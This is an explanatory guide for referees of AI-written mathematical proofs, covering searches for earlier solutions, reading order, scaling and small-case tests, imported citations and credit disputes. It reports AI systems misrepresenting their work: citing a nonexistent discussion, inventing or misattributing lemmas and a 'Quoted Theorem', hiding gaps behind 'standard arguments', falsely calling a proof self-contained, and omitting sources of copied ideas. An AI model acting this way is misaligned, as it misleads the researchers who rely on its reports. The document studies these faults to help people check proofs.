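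*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains why these solutions had gone unnoticed. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page collection by Erdős and Graham with roughly 700 citations, too many for a person to sort through for one question. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's web page. Christian Pommerenke had answered Problem 1043 in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and even the published review of that paper did not mention it. The comment relied mainly on work in his earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the researchers could check it.

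Problem 515 shows why somebody has to read the paper after finding it. The problem is about entire functions, a class of smooth functions of a complex variable, while the 1984 paper that solves it is about subharmonic functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. The link is the logarithm of the size of an entire function, which falls to minus infinity wherever the function is zero. The old theorem therefore applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows such points, and the researchers had to confirm that it does. They found GPT-5's references generally accurate, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

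People also miss earlier solutions because they search only in journals. Problem 397 asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products from distinct numbers of the form C(n), where C(n) is the number of ways to choose n objects out of 2n. Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many, because for every k from 3 upwards

C(k) × C(2k − 2) × C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) × C(2k) × C(8k² − 8k + 1).

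For k = 3 this becomes 20 × 70 × C(50) = 6 × 924 × C(49), which is true because C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). GPT-5.2 Pro, working with the formal prover Aristotle, also found a solution, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that the problem had already appeared in the 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. The answer to Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, before he asked the question, though people on social media briefly celebrated it as the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI.

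An AI system may produce a proof without indicating that it is already known. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks an error-correcting code of a certain kind must have, a question that had interested them for years. GPT-5 first argued for an answer about twice the true value, at one point citing an online discussion that did not exist. When they challenged this answer, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of a lower bound, and they found a construction that matched the bound exactly. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with the same proof as GPT-5's. A fresh query that asked GPT-5 Pro only for information about the question led directly to Alon's paper. They ran that query after hearing of the paper, so it is one favourable case and doesn't show how often such queries work. A referee can still run one with little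 effort, in a session separate from the one that produced the proof.

First Proof's organisers searched for existing answers before anybody attempted the problems. Preliminary AI tests for the second batch led them to drop two candidate problems. One reduced immediately to a published result, and the other's author withdrew it after a language model found a reference that quickly led to the answer.

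A search that finds nothing is also worth publishing. After the October episode, Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting failed AI searches on the Erdős website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* calls these a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. This evidence is weakest for results outside formal publications. When Feng and colleagues posted their paper in late January 2026, they counted Aletheia's answer to part of Problem 935 as new. Wouter van Doorn then pointed out that he had used the same construction in a website comment on 20 November 2025, under a different problem, and by 5 February Feng's group had reclassified the answer as a rediscovery. A referee whose search finds nothing should therefore write "no earlier solution found" rather than "new", and record the date and the places searched.

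## Reading the argument and finding the key step

Once the claim is fixed and the search for an earlier solution has found nothing, a referee who reads an AI-written proof in order from line one may spend days on steps that don't affect the verdict. This is because a wrong proof can consist almost entirely of correct lines. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) builds a test set from 16 of the proofs that specialists refereed in First Proof's second batch. Three are correct, and the other 13 contain 24 errors in total, an average of fewer than two each. The average is low partly because the researchers first dropped a system whose proofs had many errors each, and referees may stop listing errors once they find a fatal one.

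### An order of reading

The cases from the second batch suggest a different order:

1. Extract the chain of lemmas. Write each on one line with its assumptions, and note which later steps use it.
2. Mark the lemma that carries the difficulty.
3. Read the proof of that lemma first.
4. Check that the argument uses every hypothesis of the theorem, and that it meets the conditions of every result it applies.
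5. Test the key lemma and the theorem on small and extreme cases.
6. Read the whole proof line by line.

The first five steps can end the job early only by finding a fault. A proof that survives them still needs the sixth.

A referee can start by finding and reading the key lemma, which is the one that would make the rest of the proof routine if it were assumed, but that a specialist would not know how to prove.

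If an argument never uses one of the theorem's hypotheses, it would also prove the theorem without that hypothesis. Either the theorem is stronger than its author thought or the argument contains a mistake. A known counterexample to the stronger statement shows at once that the argument is wrong.

### Problem 4: a scaling test

Larry Guth's problem is about maps from one four-dimensional box to another. Box R has side lengths R₁ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₄, and box S has side lengths S₁ ≤ S₂ ≤ S₃ ≤ S₄. A piecewise smooth map f takes R to S and the boundary of R to the boundary of S. It has degree 1, which means roughly that it covers S once, and it doesn't increase the area of any two-dimensional surface. The task is to prove that there is a constant k > 0 such that, whenever R₁ ≤ kS₁, at least one of these inequalities holds:

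- R₃R₄ > k · S₃S₄
- R₁R₂R₃R₄ > k · S₁ · S₂^(1/2) · S₃^(3/2) · S₄

If we multiply all eight side lengths by the same number c, we can still get a suitable map between the new boxes by shrinking by c, applying f, then enlarging by c. Shrinking divides areas by c², f doesn't increase them, and enlarging multiplies them by c². The condition R₁ ≤ kS₁ also still holds, so the theorem must hold for every c. Both sides of the first inequality grow by a factor of c². Both sides of the second grow by c⁴, since 1 + 1/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4 on the right, so the factors cancel in both inequalities, as they should.

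Submission 4D failed a scaling test on its first page, where it stated two inequalities. A referee quoted by Abouzaid and colleagues noticed that scaling a box by c multiplies their left sides by c⁴ and their right sides by c⁵, so the ratio of right to left is multiplied by c. If an inequality requires the left side to be larger, it fails for large enough boxes, and if it requires the right side to be larger, it fails for small enough ones, whatever the constant. A referee can see this without knowing any of the theory.

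An inequality whose powers match may still be false or easy to prove. For example, a map that doesn't increase areas doesn't increase four-dimensional volumes either, so R₁R₂R₃R₄ ≥ S₁S₂S₃S₄. Both sides of this volume bound also grow by a factor of c⁴, but its proof takes only two lines. Guth's second inequality requires more volume by a factor of √(S₃/S₂), apart from the constant k. If S₃ = S₂, it follows from the volume bound for any k below 1. If S₃ is 100 times S₂, it requires ten times as much volume. The difficulty therefore lies in boxes where S₃ is much larger than S₂, and a referee can look for the page that deals with them.

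A referee can also check where a submission uses the fact that f is defined on the whole box R. Mathematicians had already solved a simpler version, in which f needs to be defined only on part of R, and Guth wrote in his note on the problem that the main novelty of his proof was a new way to tell the two versions apart. An argument that never uses the values of f on the whole box applies equally to the simpler version and has probably missed the new idea.

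### Problem 3: what small cases settle

Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov's problem can be stated with coins. We divide a total weight of 1 among m coins in any way and toss them all. Each lands heads with probability p, independently of the others. We set vᵢ = 1 if coin i lands heads and vᵢ = 0 otherwise. The total weight of the heads is p on average. For which values of p is the following true for every choice of weights?

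Pr[w₁v₁ + … + wₘvₘ ≥ p] ≥ p

A referee can rule out most values of p with two or three equal coins:

| Coins | Range of p | Heads needed | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, each of weight 1/2 | 1/2 < p < 1 | Both | p² | p = 0.6 gives 0.36 |
| 3, each of weight 1/3 | 1/3 < p < 1/2 | At least two | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³ | p = 0.4 gives 0.352 |

With two coins, p² is less than p. With three coins, p exceeds the probability by p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1/2. The inequality has to hold for all weights, so one set of weights that violates it at a given p is enough to refute it there. It fails for every p between 1/3 and 1, except possibly 1/2.

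It does hold at p = 1/2. Swapping heads and tails turns a total of t into 1 − t without changing any probabilities, so a total of at least 1/2 is as likely as a total of at most 1/2. At least one always happens, so each has probability at least 1/2. The cases p = 0 and p = 1 are immediate.

For the remaining values, above 0 and up to 1/3, small cases can't give a proof because there are infinitely many ways to choose the weights, but they can still expose bad arguments. A single coin of weight 1 reaches the target with probability exactly p, so the bound can't be improved. Any lemma that implies a strictly larger probability for all weights is therefore false, and an estimate that loses even 1% is too weak to prove the bound.

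Milojević and Sudakov proved the inequality only for p ≤ 10⁻⁴⁶, by connecting the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, an almost 40-year-old statement about how many k-element subsets of a list of numbers have a nonnegative sum. They suspect that proving the inequality for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the full conjecture. A submission that claims the whole range in a few pages therefore deserves suspicion before anyone reads it.

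Submission 3C made that claim, and its chain is short:

| Step | Content | What the referees found |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma 1 | Compares arbitrary weights with equal weights | The cited source does not contain it |
| Lemma 2 | Estimates the probability for equal weights | The cited source does not contain it |
| Conclusion | Deduces the inequality for p up to 1/3 | Straightforward, and apparently correct |

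Lemma 1 is the hard step because it removes the infinite choice of weights, which was the whole problem. The referees observed that even a slightly weaker version, with "less than or equal to" in place of "less than", would imply a form of another open conjecture. Submission 3B also depended on a comparison lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it.

The other two submissions made smaller claims. Submission 3D proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and asserted that it fails for every other value except 0. Refuting that assertion takes a proof that the inequality holds for some other p, because a failed search for weights that violate it doesn't show that there are none. Submission 3A proved the inequality for p = 2/k whenever k is at least 6, a family of values that appears to be new. This refutes 3D's assertion, because the family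 includes 2/7, which is not of the form 1/k.

### Faults that show up in the chain

In 8C, an attempt at Sam Payne and Jidong Wang's problem about reversing an order, the fault was at the key step. The submission was readable and covered easy material at length, but where it needed a substantial justification it had only one vague paragraph, which appealed to standard arguments and cited important but irrelevant works. All the referees rejected it. Payne and Wang had expected the final verification to be the hard part, and gave a sufficiently advanced AI system only a 40–50% chance of carrying it out clearly and correctly. When "by standard arguments" appears where the specialists expected trouble, the referee should try to write the argument out. If that takes more than a few minutes, the text has a gap.

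Submission 4B, which proved a weaker theorem than Guth's, shows why it is useful to note where each lemma is used. It was long and proved many trivialities. It also had a long discussion of an estimate that appears in Guth's own solution, and a referee who recognised the estimate might have taken it for progress. But nothing later in the submission depended on the estimate, so a list of lemmas made at step 1 would have no entry for it under "used in". The submission ended with some possibly interesting ideas but drew no real conclusion from them.

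In 6D the referees found no mathematical error until the end. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's problem starts with a tree, a network without closed loops, in which each point has a whole-number weight. The points generate a lattice, in which any two elements u and v have a whole-number product u · v. The product of a point with itself is its weight, and u · u is positive for every nonzero element u. Exactly one point has a weight smaller than its number of links. The task is to prove that some point is irreducible, meaning that it is not a sum a + b of nonzero elements with a · b ≥ 0.

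Part of this is easy. If a point u has weight 1, and u = a + b with a · b ≥ 0, then

1 = u · u = a · a + 2(a · b) + b · b ≥ 1 + 0 + 1 = 2,

which is impossible, so u is irreducible. Trees without such a point need a real idea, and Greene and McCoy worked on the problem for four to five months. Submission 6D listed definitions, did some preliminary calculations, split the proof into cases and solved an easy one. It made no progress on the hard part and finished with an unjustified claim that settled everything. Somebody reading from line one would have confirmed page after page of correct mathematics first. Reading the last deduction early, and asking which case or lemma supports it, finds this fault much faster.

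### Correct proofs that resist checking

According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid thinks one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

Submission 6B solved Greene and McCoy's problem, and all three referees judged it correct and complete. But one warned that its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated that the proof was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another found it fairly routine to check, though not much help in understanding why the result is true. A referee who gets stuck in a proof like this can group the steps under the lemmas they help prove before checking them. This takes time, but it shows whether the proof is circular or just badly organised.

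Submission 7B correctly showed that the space in Sucharit Sarkar's problem is not always contractible (able to be shrunk continuously to a point). It was far too long and used its own term, "admissible", throughout without defining it. The referees took the word to mean a condition from the problem statement, and on that reading the mathematics was correct. In such a case the referee has to fix one meaning and check every use against it, because a proof that works only if the word changes meaning has a gap. 7B was the only submission for which the referees agreed that a correct argument fell below publication standard. 7C was one of the better written solutions to the same problem, but it was difficult to verify because it hardly indicated which of several methods it was using to calculate the space's homology (roughly, its holes).

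A correct proof can also be hard to check because it takes a route that the referee doesn't expect. Problem 5, by Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti, is about a random differential equation. One can picture a string that is jostled by random noise and gets an infinitely concentrated push wherever its height is zero. The question is whether the motion can have more than one statistical equilibrium. Mattingly wrote that the push is too irregular for the classical methods to apply, including one based on Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process that has a push with one that doesn't.

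Submission 5A used Girsanov's theorem anyway. It first proved an estimate, Lemma 1, that bounds the accumulated effect of the push. The proof of Lemma 1 uses Khoa Lê's stochastic sewing lemma, which builds up such quantities from many short time intervals. Given this bound, the push can be treated as a small disturbance of a well-understood equation, and uniqueness follows by a classical argument. The human solution also used estimates of this kind, but in a different way, and 5A proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees gave 5A the highest rating.

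A referee checking 5A can use Mattingly's objection to the classical methods to find the key step, which is where the argument overcomes the irregular push. That step is Lemma 1, although the text gives no indication of the lemma's importance before the proof. In submission 5C, on the same problem, the AI system labelled the "key point" and then misquoted a theorem there, so an AI system can correctly describe where the difficulty lies even when its proof is wrong.

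### Experts who checked GPT-5 in their own field

A few specialists gave an AI system problems from their own research area and checked the answers themselves. Later, the referees of the second batch worked in panels.

In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five conjectures about maximising submodular functions. These functions assign values to sets of items that can replace one another, like a computer and a tablet, but don't gain value together, as a left and a right shoe do. The researchers supplied one or two source papers with each problem, but not the answer they expected. They wanted the conjectures to be easy enough that a strong student could solve all five within a day.

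| Problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | Nearly correct proofs |
| 2 | A nearly correct proof of a different guarantee, which refuted the researchers' conjecture |
| 4 | Failure on a problem that required combining two papers |
| 5 | The algorithm that the researchers had in mind, with an incorrect analysis |

The wrong proofs for Problems 4 and 5 at first looked plausible and even convincing, and Feldman and Karbasi found the deep flaws only when they examined the details. They had chosen Problem 5 believing it was easy to solve, and later decided it was harder.

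Their comments on Problem 1 give an example of an unchecked hypothesis. The problem is to maximise the sum of two functions, G and H, of vectors whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1, where G never decreases when a coordinate grows. The algorithm builds up a vector y, and the proof compares y with the best vector o using z = y + (1 − y)o, calculated coordinate by coordinate. GPT-5 applied an inequality for adding a vector v to y without checking that v ≤ 1 − y, which the inequality requires. The condition does hold, because v is (1 − y)o here and no coordinate of o exceeds 1.

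GPT-5 also used the bound G(z) ≥ G(o) without saying that it depends on G never decreasing. The bound can fail otherwise. For example, G(x) = x(1 − x) has the other properties that GPT-5 listed, but it rises and then falls. If y and o are both 1/2, then z is 3/4, and G(z) = 3/16 is smaller than G(o) = 1/4. Neither omission breaks the proof, because the problem includes the assumption that G never decreases. A referee who asked where the proof uses that assumption would have found the second omission at once.

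GPT-5 wrote that its proof was self-contained, but it only explained how to adapt a proof in the attached paper and skipped many of the parts that stayed the same, so anyone checking it needs that paper too. GPT-5 answered in less than three minutes, but Feldman and Karbasi said they tested only five conjectures and one model because checking the answers was laborious.

Diez, da Maia and Nourdin (2025), in *Mathematical research with GPT-5*, chose the Malliavin–Stein method, a set of techniques in probability that Nourdin helped to invent. It measures how close a random quantity is to the normal distribution, or bell curve. For the quantities they studied, it is enough to look at the fourth cumulant κ₄, which is the average of the fourth power minus 3 and is zero for a bell curve. A recent theorem showed that sums of two such quantities, one of odd order p and one of even order q, approach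 the bell curve as κ₄ approaches zero. The theorem didn't give the speed, and the researchers asked GPT-5 to find it. As far as they knew, nobody had worked on the question, though they didn't consider it especially hard.

The first answer had the right approach and a broadly correct statement, but it also had a wrong formula for a covariance, which the researchers say could have invalidated the whole proof. When they asked GPT-5 to check the formula and give details, it produced another incorrect formula and a wrong explanation. They then named the false step:

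(p + q)! ‖u ⊗ v‖² = p! q! ‖u‖² ‖v‖²

Here u and v are functions of p and q variables, ‖ ‖ measures their size, and u ⊗ v is a symmetrised version of their product. GPT-5 corrected the argument only after this. The error appears in the smallest allowed case, p = 1 and q = 2. Let u(x) = h(x) and v(x, y) = h(x)h(y) for some function h of size 1. All three sizes are then 1, so the left side is 3! = 6 and the right side is 1! × 2! = 2.

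Something similar happened when the researchers asked GPT-5 to extend the result to random quantities built from Poisson processes, which model events that occur at random times or places. GPT-5's argument accounted for the main difference from the first setting but missed that a certain covariance can't be negative. When they asked whether a paper they had supplied contained anything that would show this, its answer was "short answer: no". They then pointed to formula 2.4 in that paper, and GPT-5 immediately derived the fact from it. In both settings the model repaired the argument once the researchers had found the fault, and a general request to check again did not help.

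The posted proof still contains an error in the final combination of estimates. The inequalities it lists bound a variance by a + b + 12c, where a, b and c are nonnegative and κ₄ = a + b + 6c. The proof then gives 1.5κ₄ as an upper bound, but when a and b are both zero, the inequalities give only 12c, which is 2κ₄. The theorem still holds, because one part of the variance has odd order and the rest has even order, so the cross terms between them vanish. Using this lowers the bound to two thirds of κ₄. Testing the extreme case takes a minute and reveals an error that three specialists missed after going over the argument carefully.

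Diez and colleagues had hoped that GPT-5 would save them time in the exploratory phase, but it took them more time because they had to verify everything it produced and keep steering it towards corrections.

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines the ten proofs that OpenAI released that August. It specifies the versions it covers, a manuscript dated 1 August and a snapshot of the code from 2 August. It also distinguishes arguments that somebody has reconstructed, results accepted from the literature, and questions that remain open. Other referees can put one of these three labels beside each lemma in their list, so that the next reader knows which parts nobody has yet worked through.

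Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests. GPT-5 dates from August 2025. OpenAI's entry in the second batch, in mid-2026, was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and GPT-6 Astra replaced it in the third batch in October. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems in that batch. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in the second batch, but Jiang and colleagues warn against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. According to Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026), a project was already using a later version by 30 November.

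The older error rates are therefore a poor guide to the newest systems, but referees may still receive proofs from weaker ones. Anyone can download and run the model Kimi K3, for example. In the third batch, every submission from the harness built on Kimi K3 contained major errors, and reviewers judged it generally less capable than OpenAI's leading model of December 2025.

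## Checking citations, imported results and credit

A proof usually takes some of its lemmas from the literature, with a citation in place of an argument. A referee can't tell whether these imported results are sound by rereading the proof, because the evidence is in another document. Bad imports caused several of the failures in First Proof's second batch. A missing citation is a different fault, which mainly denies credit to an earlier author.

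### Why one false import is enough

A proof that relies on imported results shows that the theorem is true if all of those results are true. If one is false, the proof gives no reason to believe the theorem, even when every other step is correct.

A well-known theorem provides an example. If a prime number p divides a², then p divides a. Suppose an AI system imports this theorem without the word "prime" and uses it with p = 4 to show that √4 is not a fraction:

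1. Suppose √4 = a/b, where a and b are whole numbers with no common factor.
2. Then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a². By the import, 4 divides a.
3. Write a = 4c. Then 16c² = 4b², so b² = 4c², and 4 divides b². By the import, 4 divides b.
4. So a and b have the common factor 4, which contradicts line 1.

The algebra is correct, but √4 is 2. The imported result fails here because 4 divides 2² but not 2. With 3 in place of 4 and 9 in place of 16, these lines are the usual proof that √3 is irrational, so a reader who knows that proof might accept this one.

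Some bad imports do little damage. If nothing later depends on the imported result, the referee can cross it out, and if the result is true and published elsewhere, the proof only needs a better reference. It therefore makes sense to start with the imports that the key step uses, but the referee also has to check every other import that the theorem depends on. If a proof needs ten imports, and each has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%.

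### Five checks for each import

The referee first writes down the imported statement as the proof uses it, which may differ from how the proof introduces it. The checks then go in this order:

1. The source exists.
2. It contains the statement, at the same strength.
3. Its hypotheses hold in the present setting.
4. Its definitions agree with those in the proof.
5. The statement is not the problem itself under another name.

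A referee can complete the first check in a minute by searching for the title, but the other four require opening the source. A title search would not have exposed the faulty imported results in submissions 3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 8A or 10D, because the AI systems cited real publications and misreported their contents.

Software can do part of this work. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for proofs in theoretical computer science, compares each cited statement with the original before scoring begins. But the harnesses in First Proof's second batch also tried to check their citations, and Abouzaid and colleagues still found many failures.

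### Statements that the source does not contain

Submission 3C's attempted proof of the inequality about weighted coins relied on two lemmas that its cited sources do not contain. Submission 3B relied on two similar lemmas, also misattributed, and neither submission gave a valid derivation.

The referees doubted 3C's comparison lemma because of Csóka's open conjecture, which they thought likely to be at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. A referee who can't obtain a source can also ask what else the imported result would prove. If it would settle a well-known open question, the citation is almost certainly wrong, because specialists would have noticed.

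3C came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and 3B came from a University of California, Los Angeles, harness that uses the same model. Two systems with the same base model may well produce the same convenient made-up theorem, so the resemblance between the two submissions is not evidence for the lemmas.

8A is a harder case because the result it imports may be true. The submission relied on the claim that a certain equation describes a flag of valuated matroids. A matroid records which sets of elements are independent, in a sense that generalises independence of vectors. A valuated matroid attaches numbers to this record, and a flag is a nested sequence of such objects. The submission called the claim a known fact and cited two sources, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant.

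The referees concluded that the general fact is not in the literature. They thought it was probably true, spent a lot of time on it and came up with some ideas for a proof, but agreed that a full proof would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and in the end the editors rejected the paper.

A referee can easily miss that a cited theorem covers only a special case of what the proof needs, because the source deals with the right objects and contains a similar theorem. To catch the error, the referee needs the required statement written out with its full range, such as "for every matroid", and has to find that range in the source.

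### One word too strong

5C tried to prove that the randomly jostled string has only one statistical equilibrium. Its source did contain a relevant theorem, but 5C overstated it. The theorem is about the string's behaviour, averaged over time, from a given starting shape. By the theorem, any outcome with probability zero in the equilibrium also has probability zero from that start. 5C claimed this for every starting shape, but the theorem gives it only for almost every one, meaning all except a collection that has probability zero in the equilibrium.

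The exceptions matter because a second equilibrium could consist entirely of them. For example, a system with two positions, A and B, that never moves has two equilibria, staying at A and staying at B. The conclusion holds at A and fails at B, but B has probability zero under the first equilibrium, so the conclusion holds for almost every start by that measure. The "almost every" version can therefore be true even when there are two equilibria.

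Submission 5A had to prove a property of this kind, and its Lemma 1 was the main ingredient. 5C relied on a misquoted result instead. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate. A referee from outside the field can at least check that the words defining a theorem's scope, such as "every", "almost every", "some" and "for large enough n", match those in the source.

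### Hypotheses and definitions that do not match

A theorem can be true and accurately quoted from a real source but still not apply. Richard Schwartz's problem grew out of a theorem he published in 2025 about Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. He proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The theorem's main hypothesis is that every length within the strip stays the same, because paper bends without stretching. The maps in the new problem stretch some lengths and shrink others. Submission 2D applied the theorem directly to these maps, and the referees rejected the submission.

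Sometimes a cited theorem does help, but the proof omits the long argument needed to apply it. Problem 10, by Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli, is to prove that certain von Neumann algebras (algebras of infinite-dimensional operators) have a property called proper proximality. 10C cited a paper for the main technical result it needed but gave no hint of how to apply it. One referee wrote that the approach works but is "by no means obvious or routine". All three referees recommended major revisions instead of rejection because the overall strategy was coherent.

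10D invented a definition of "properly proximal" and attributed it to a paper that is older than the real definition for algebras of this generality. A referee can catch this kind of error quickly by comparing dates. The problem's author also warned that arguments about groups do not always carry over to von Neumann algebras, although his own proof follows one that he and Changying Ding had used for groups. When two neighbouring fields use the same term, the referee should check which field's definition the cited theorem uses.

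### The problem under another name

Submission 4C stated a "Quoted Theorem" and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of Larry Guth's paper *Area-expanding embeddings of rectangles*. The quoted theorem was essentially the statement Guth had asked the AI systems to prove, so the rest of the submission was a trivial deduction. All three referees noticed that Guth's paper contains no such statement.

The exact proposition number made the citation look careful, but it was not evidence that the citation was accurate. It did let a referee check the citation quickly. Showing that a bare reference to a long paper was wrong would have taken much longer, which is a good reason to ask for a theorem number with every imported result.

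The fifth check is useful even when the source does contain the statement. The proof may then be valid, but the problem already has a published solution, and the referee's report should say so. If the source doesn't contain the statement, the proof has assumed what it was meant to prove. An import needs this check if almost no work remains in the proof once the import is granted.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wrote 4C from a prompt that asked for "complete proofs or careful citations" and told it not to return until it had a complete proof. Such a prompt may encourage a model to invent a citation when it can't find a proof, but First Proof did not test this by running the same problems with a different prompt. The best submission on Guth's problem came from ProofCouncil, which was developed at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University and at the time was built mainly on the same model. The submission made some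 real progress and included a clear statement that it had not proved the result. The referees rejected this submission too, but a mathematician could use it.

### Correct proofs that leave out their sources

The three submissions that solved Schwartz's problem all followed his 2025 paper:

| Submission | What it took from the paper | Whether it cited the paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | The first half, in some places line by line, with its terms and labels | No | Minor revisions |
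| 2B | The proof of the lower bound, lightly disguised, with its labels | No, though it cited two earlier authors on Möbius bands | Minor revisions |
| 2C | The same strategy as 2B | Yes, but only as background for the second half | Minor revisions |

2D failed although it named the paper as the source of its lower bound, while 2A and 2B passed without mentioning it. The difference was mathematical, because Schwartz had phrased the problem so that nobody could apply his published results directly. An AI system had to find a new proof or translate his old one to the new kind of map, and 2A, 2B and 2C translated it correctly. The second half of 2A contained a construction from six triangles that surprised and impressed the referees.

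But Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew his earlier solution could solve the new problem fairly quickly, while one who didn't might work on it for years. He had worked on the original question off and on for about four years. The AI systems left out the source of the idea that had taken longest to find. One reviewer of 2B, evidently Schwartz, called the omission "pretty shocking" in view of the other papers it cited.

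The organisers classed a revision as major if someone would need to review the correction, and as minor if not. Their rule against demanding major revisions for bad citations alone follows from this, because an author can add a reference without changing the proof. The referees of 2C pointed out that their comments already supplied what the paper needed.

The objection is that a journal would treat a human author very differently. Abouzaid and colleagues themselves wrote that the copying in 2A would probably have led to immediate rejection. Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that if a human had left out so many citations, "one might call it plagiarism". She also called the lack of citations "egregious" (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*).

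The rule is defensible for testing whether AI systems can produce correct proofs, but less so if readers take "solved" to mean that the system thought of the main idea. The separate attribution score in the third batch reduces the risk of that misreading.

Missing citations can also make the mathematics worse. 9A listed the right references but didn't cite them in the text, and it described some results from recent papers as standard, which made the proof harder to check. 3A never connected its central tool with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. That connection could have led to a published theorem by Pokrovskiy, which would have allowed 3A to match the human result for very small p, in addition to the special values it proved.

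It is often impossible to tell whether a model copied an idea or found it independently. The referees of 1B and 1C faced this question because both submissions resembled work by Dan Turetsky but cited neither him nor anyone who had used his technique. One referee thought it reasonably likely that the AI systems had been exposed to the work, partly because the problem shared keywords with the title of Turetsky's paper, but worded the accusation conditionally. A referee can ask for the citation in either case, because readers need to know where the technique comes from.

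### How often citations fail

In the second batch, referees reported missing or incorrect references in at least 24 of the 39 solutions. At least 11 of the 17 solutions that passed had such a problem. The two faults went with very different verdicts among the 24:

| Fault | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or was invented | 3 | 10 |
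| Only missing citations | 8 | 3 |

The numbers are small, and the referees' verdicts depended partly on the citations, since a false import was often the reason for a rejection. Still, the pattern supports treating an incorrect citation as a warning about the proof and a missing one as mainly a problem of credit.

In the third batch, reviewers judged the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of GPT-6 Astra's. ProofCouncil solved nine problems correctly and Astra seven, so at least two of ProofCouncil's correct solutions and three of Astra's had inadequate citations. Both systems ran with web search on, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so lack of access to the literature doesn't explain the inadequate citations.

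First Proof concluded that the leading models cite the literature substantially better than before. The second batch's figures support this, with reference problems in nine of ten solutions by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and six of nine by ProofCouncil. But the size of the improvement is uncertain, because a solution in the second batch could be flagged for one misplaced reference, while a solution in the third could contain a small slip and still count as having adequate citations.

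### The dispute over OpenAI's ten results

OpenAI published its ten Astra results at the start of August 2026 in a paper of nearly 250 pages. The announcement originally described the problems as ones that "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade" (copied on 1 August by Willison, 2026). Within days, mathematicians objected to the treatment of earlier work in two of the ten results.

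One was about sphere packing, the question of how tightly equal balls can fill space, in a very large number of dimensions. Astra's proof improved the best known upper bound. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depended on an argument from a 2016 paper by him and a collaborator, and that OpenAI had presented the argument as its own. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, he called the behaviour deliberate and "completely systematic", and said it pointed to research misconduct.

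A statement on Yeshiva University's website, *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, adds that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned a paper from March 2016 as its first result. An hour later, OpenAI's own posting ranked above it. These search terms were not obscure, though they are easier to choose when one already knows the answer. OpenAI's announcement describes the new bound as reaching the "Cohn–Elkies threshold", and the Mellin transform is a standard tool that a referee could have noticed in the proof. A search for an earlier solution might have missed the paper, because the new bound wasn't in it, so a referee looking for missing credit has to search for the method as well as the result.

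The other dispute was about groups, which are collections of operations that one can combine and undo. A group is sofic if permutations of a finite set can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. Nobody knew whether every group is sofic until Astra produced one that isn't. The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, announced that the proof relies on two central results, one by Kun and one by Kun and Andreas Thom. The institute has an interest in its own researchers getting credit, but Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues also traced the key step to two papers, from 2016 and 2019.

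Fournier-Facio's complaint was different from Miller's. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper, but he objected to the claim in the publicity that progress had stopped. The 2019 paper was only seven years old. OpenAI could have answered that the two papers supplied tools but made no progress on the main question, but a reader of the announcement would not have learned that the tools were recent. Thom, whose work the proof used, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

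OpenAI told Scientific American that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It planned "small updates" to the paper that week and changed the claim about a decade without progress. In its revised wording, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* argues that attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, and that it would be wrong to claim human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI. This addresses how credit is divided between the company's staff and its model, but Miller had complained about credit to the people whose ideas the model had used.

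The published evidence for the sphere-packing charge is good in one respect, because Miller identified a specific earlier argument and anyone can compare the two papers. The evidence of a deliberate omission is weak, since neither that comparison nor the Google search shows that somebody at OpenAI knew of his paper and chose to leave it out. Miller is the only person the article quotes alleging misconduct, although its headline refers to "experts". But OpenAI can't blame the omission on the model alone, since its staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help and could have run the search.

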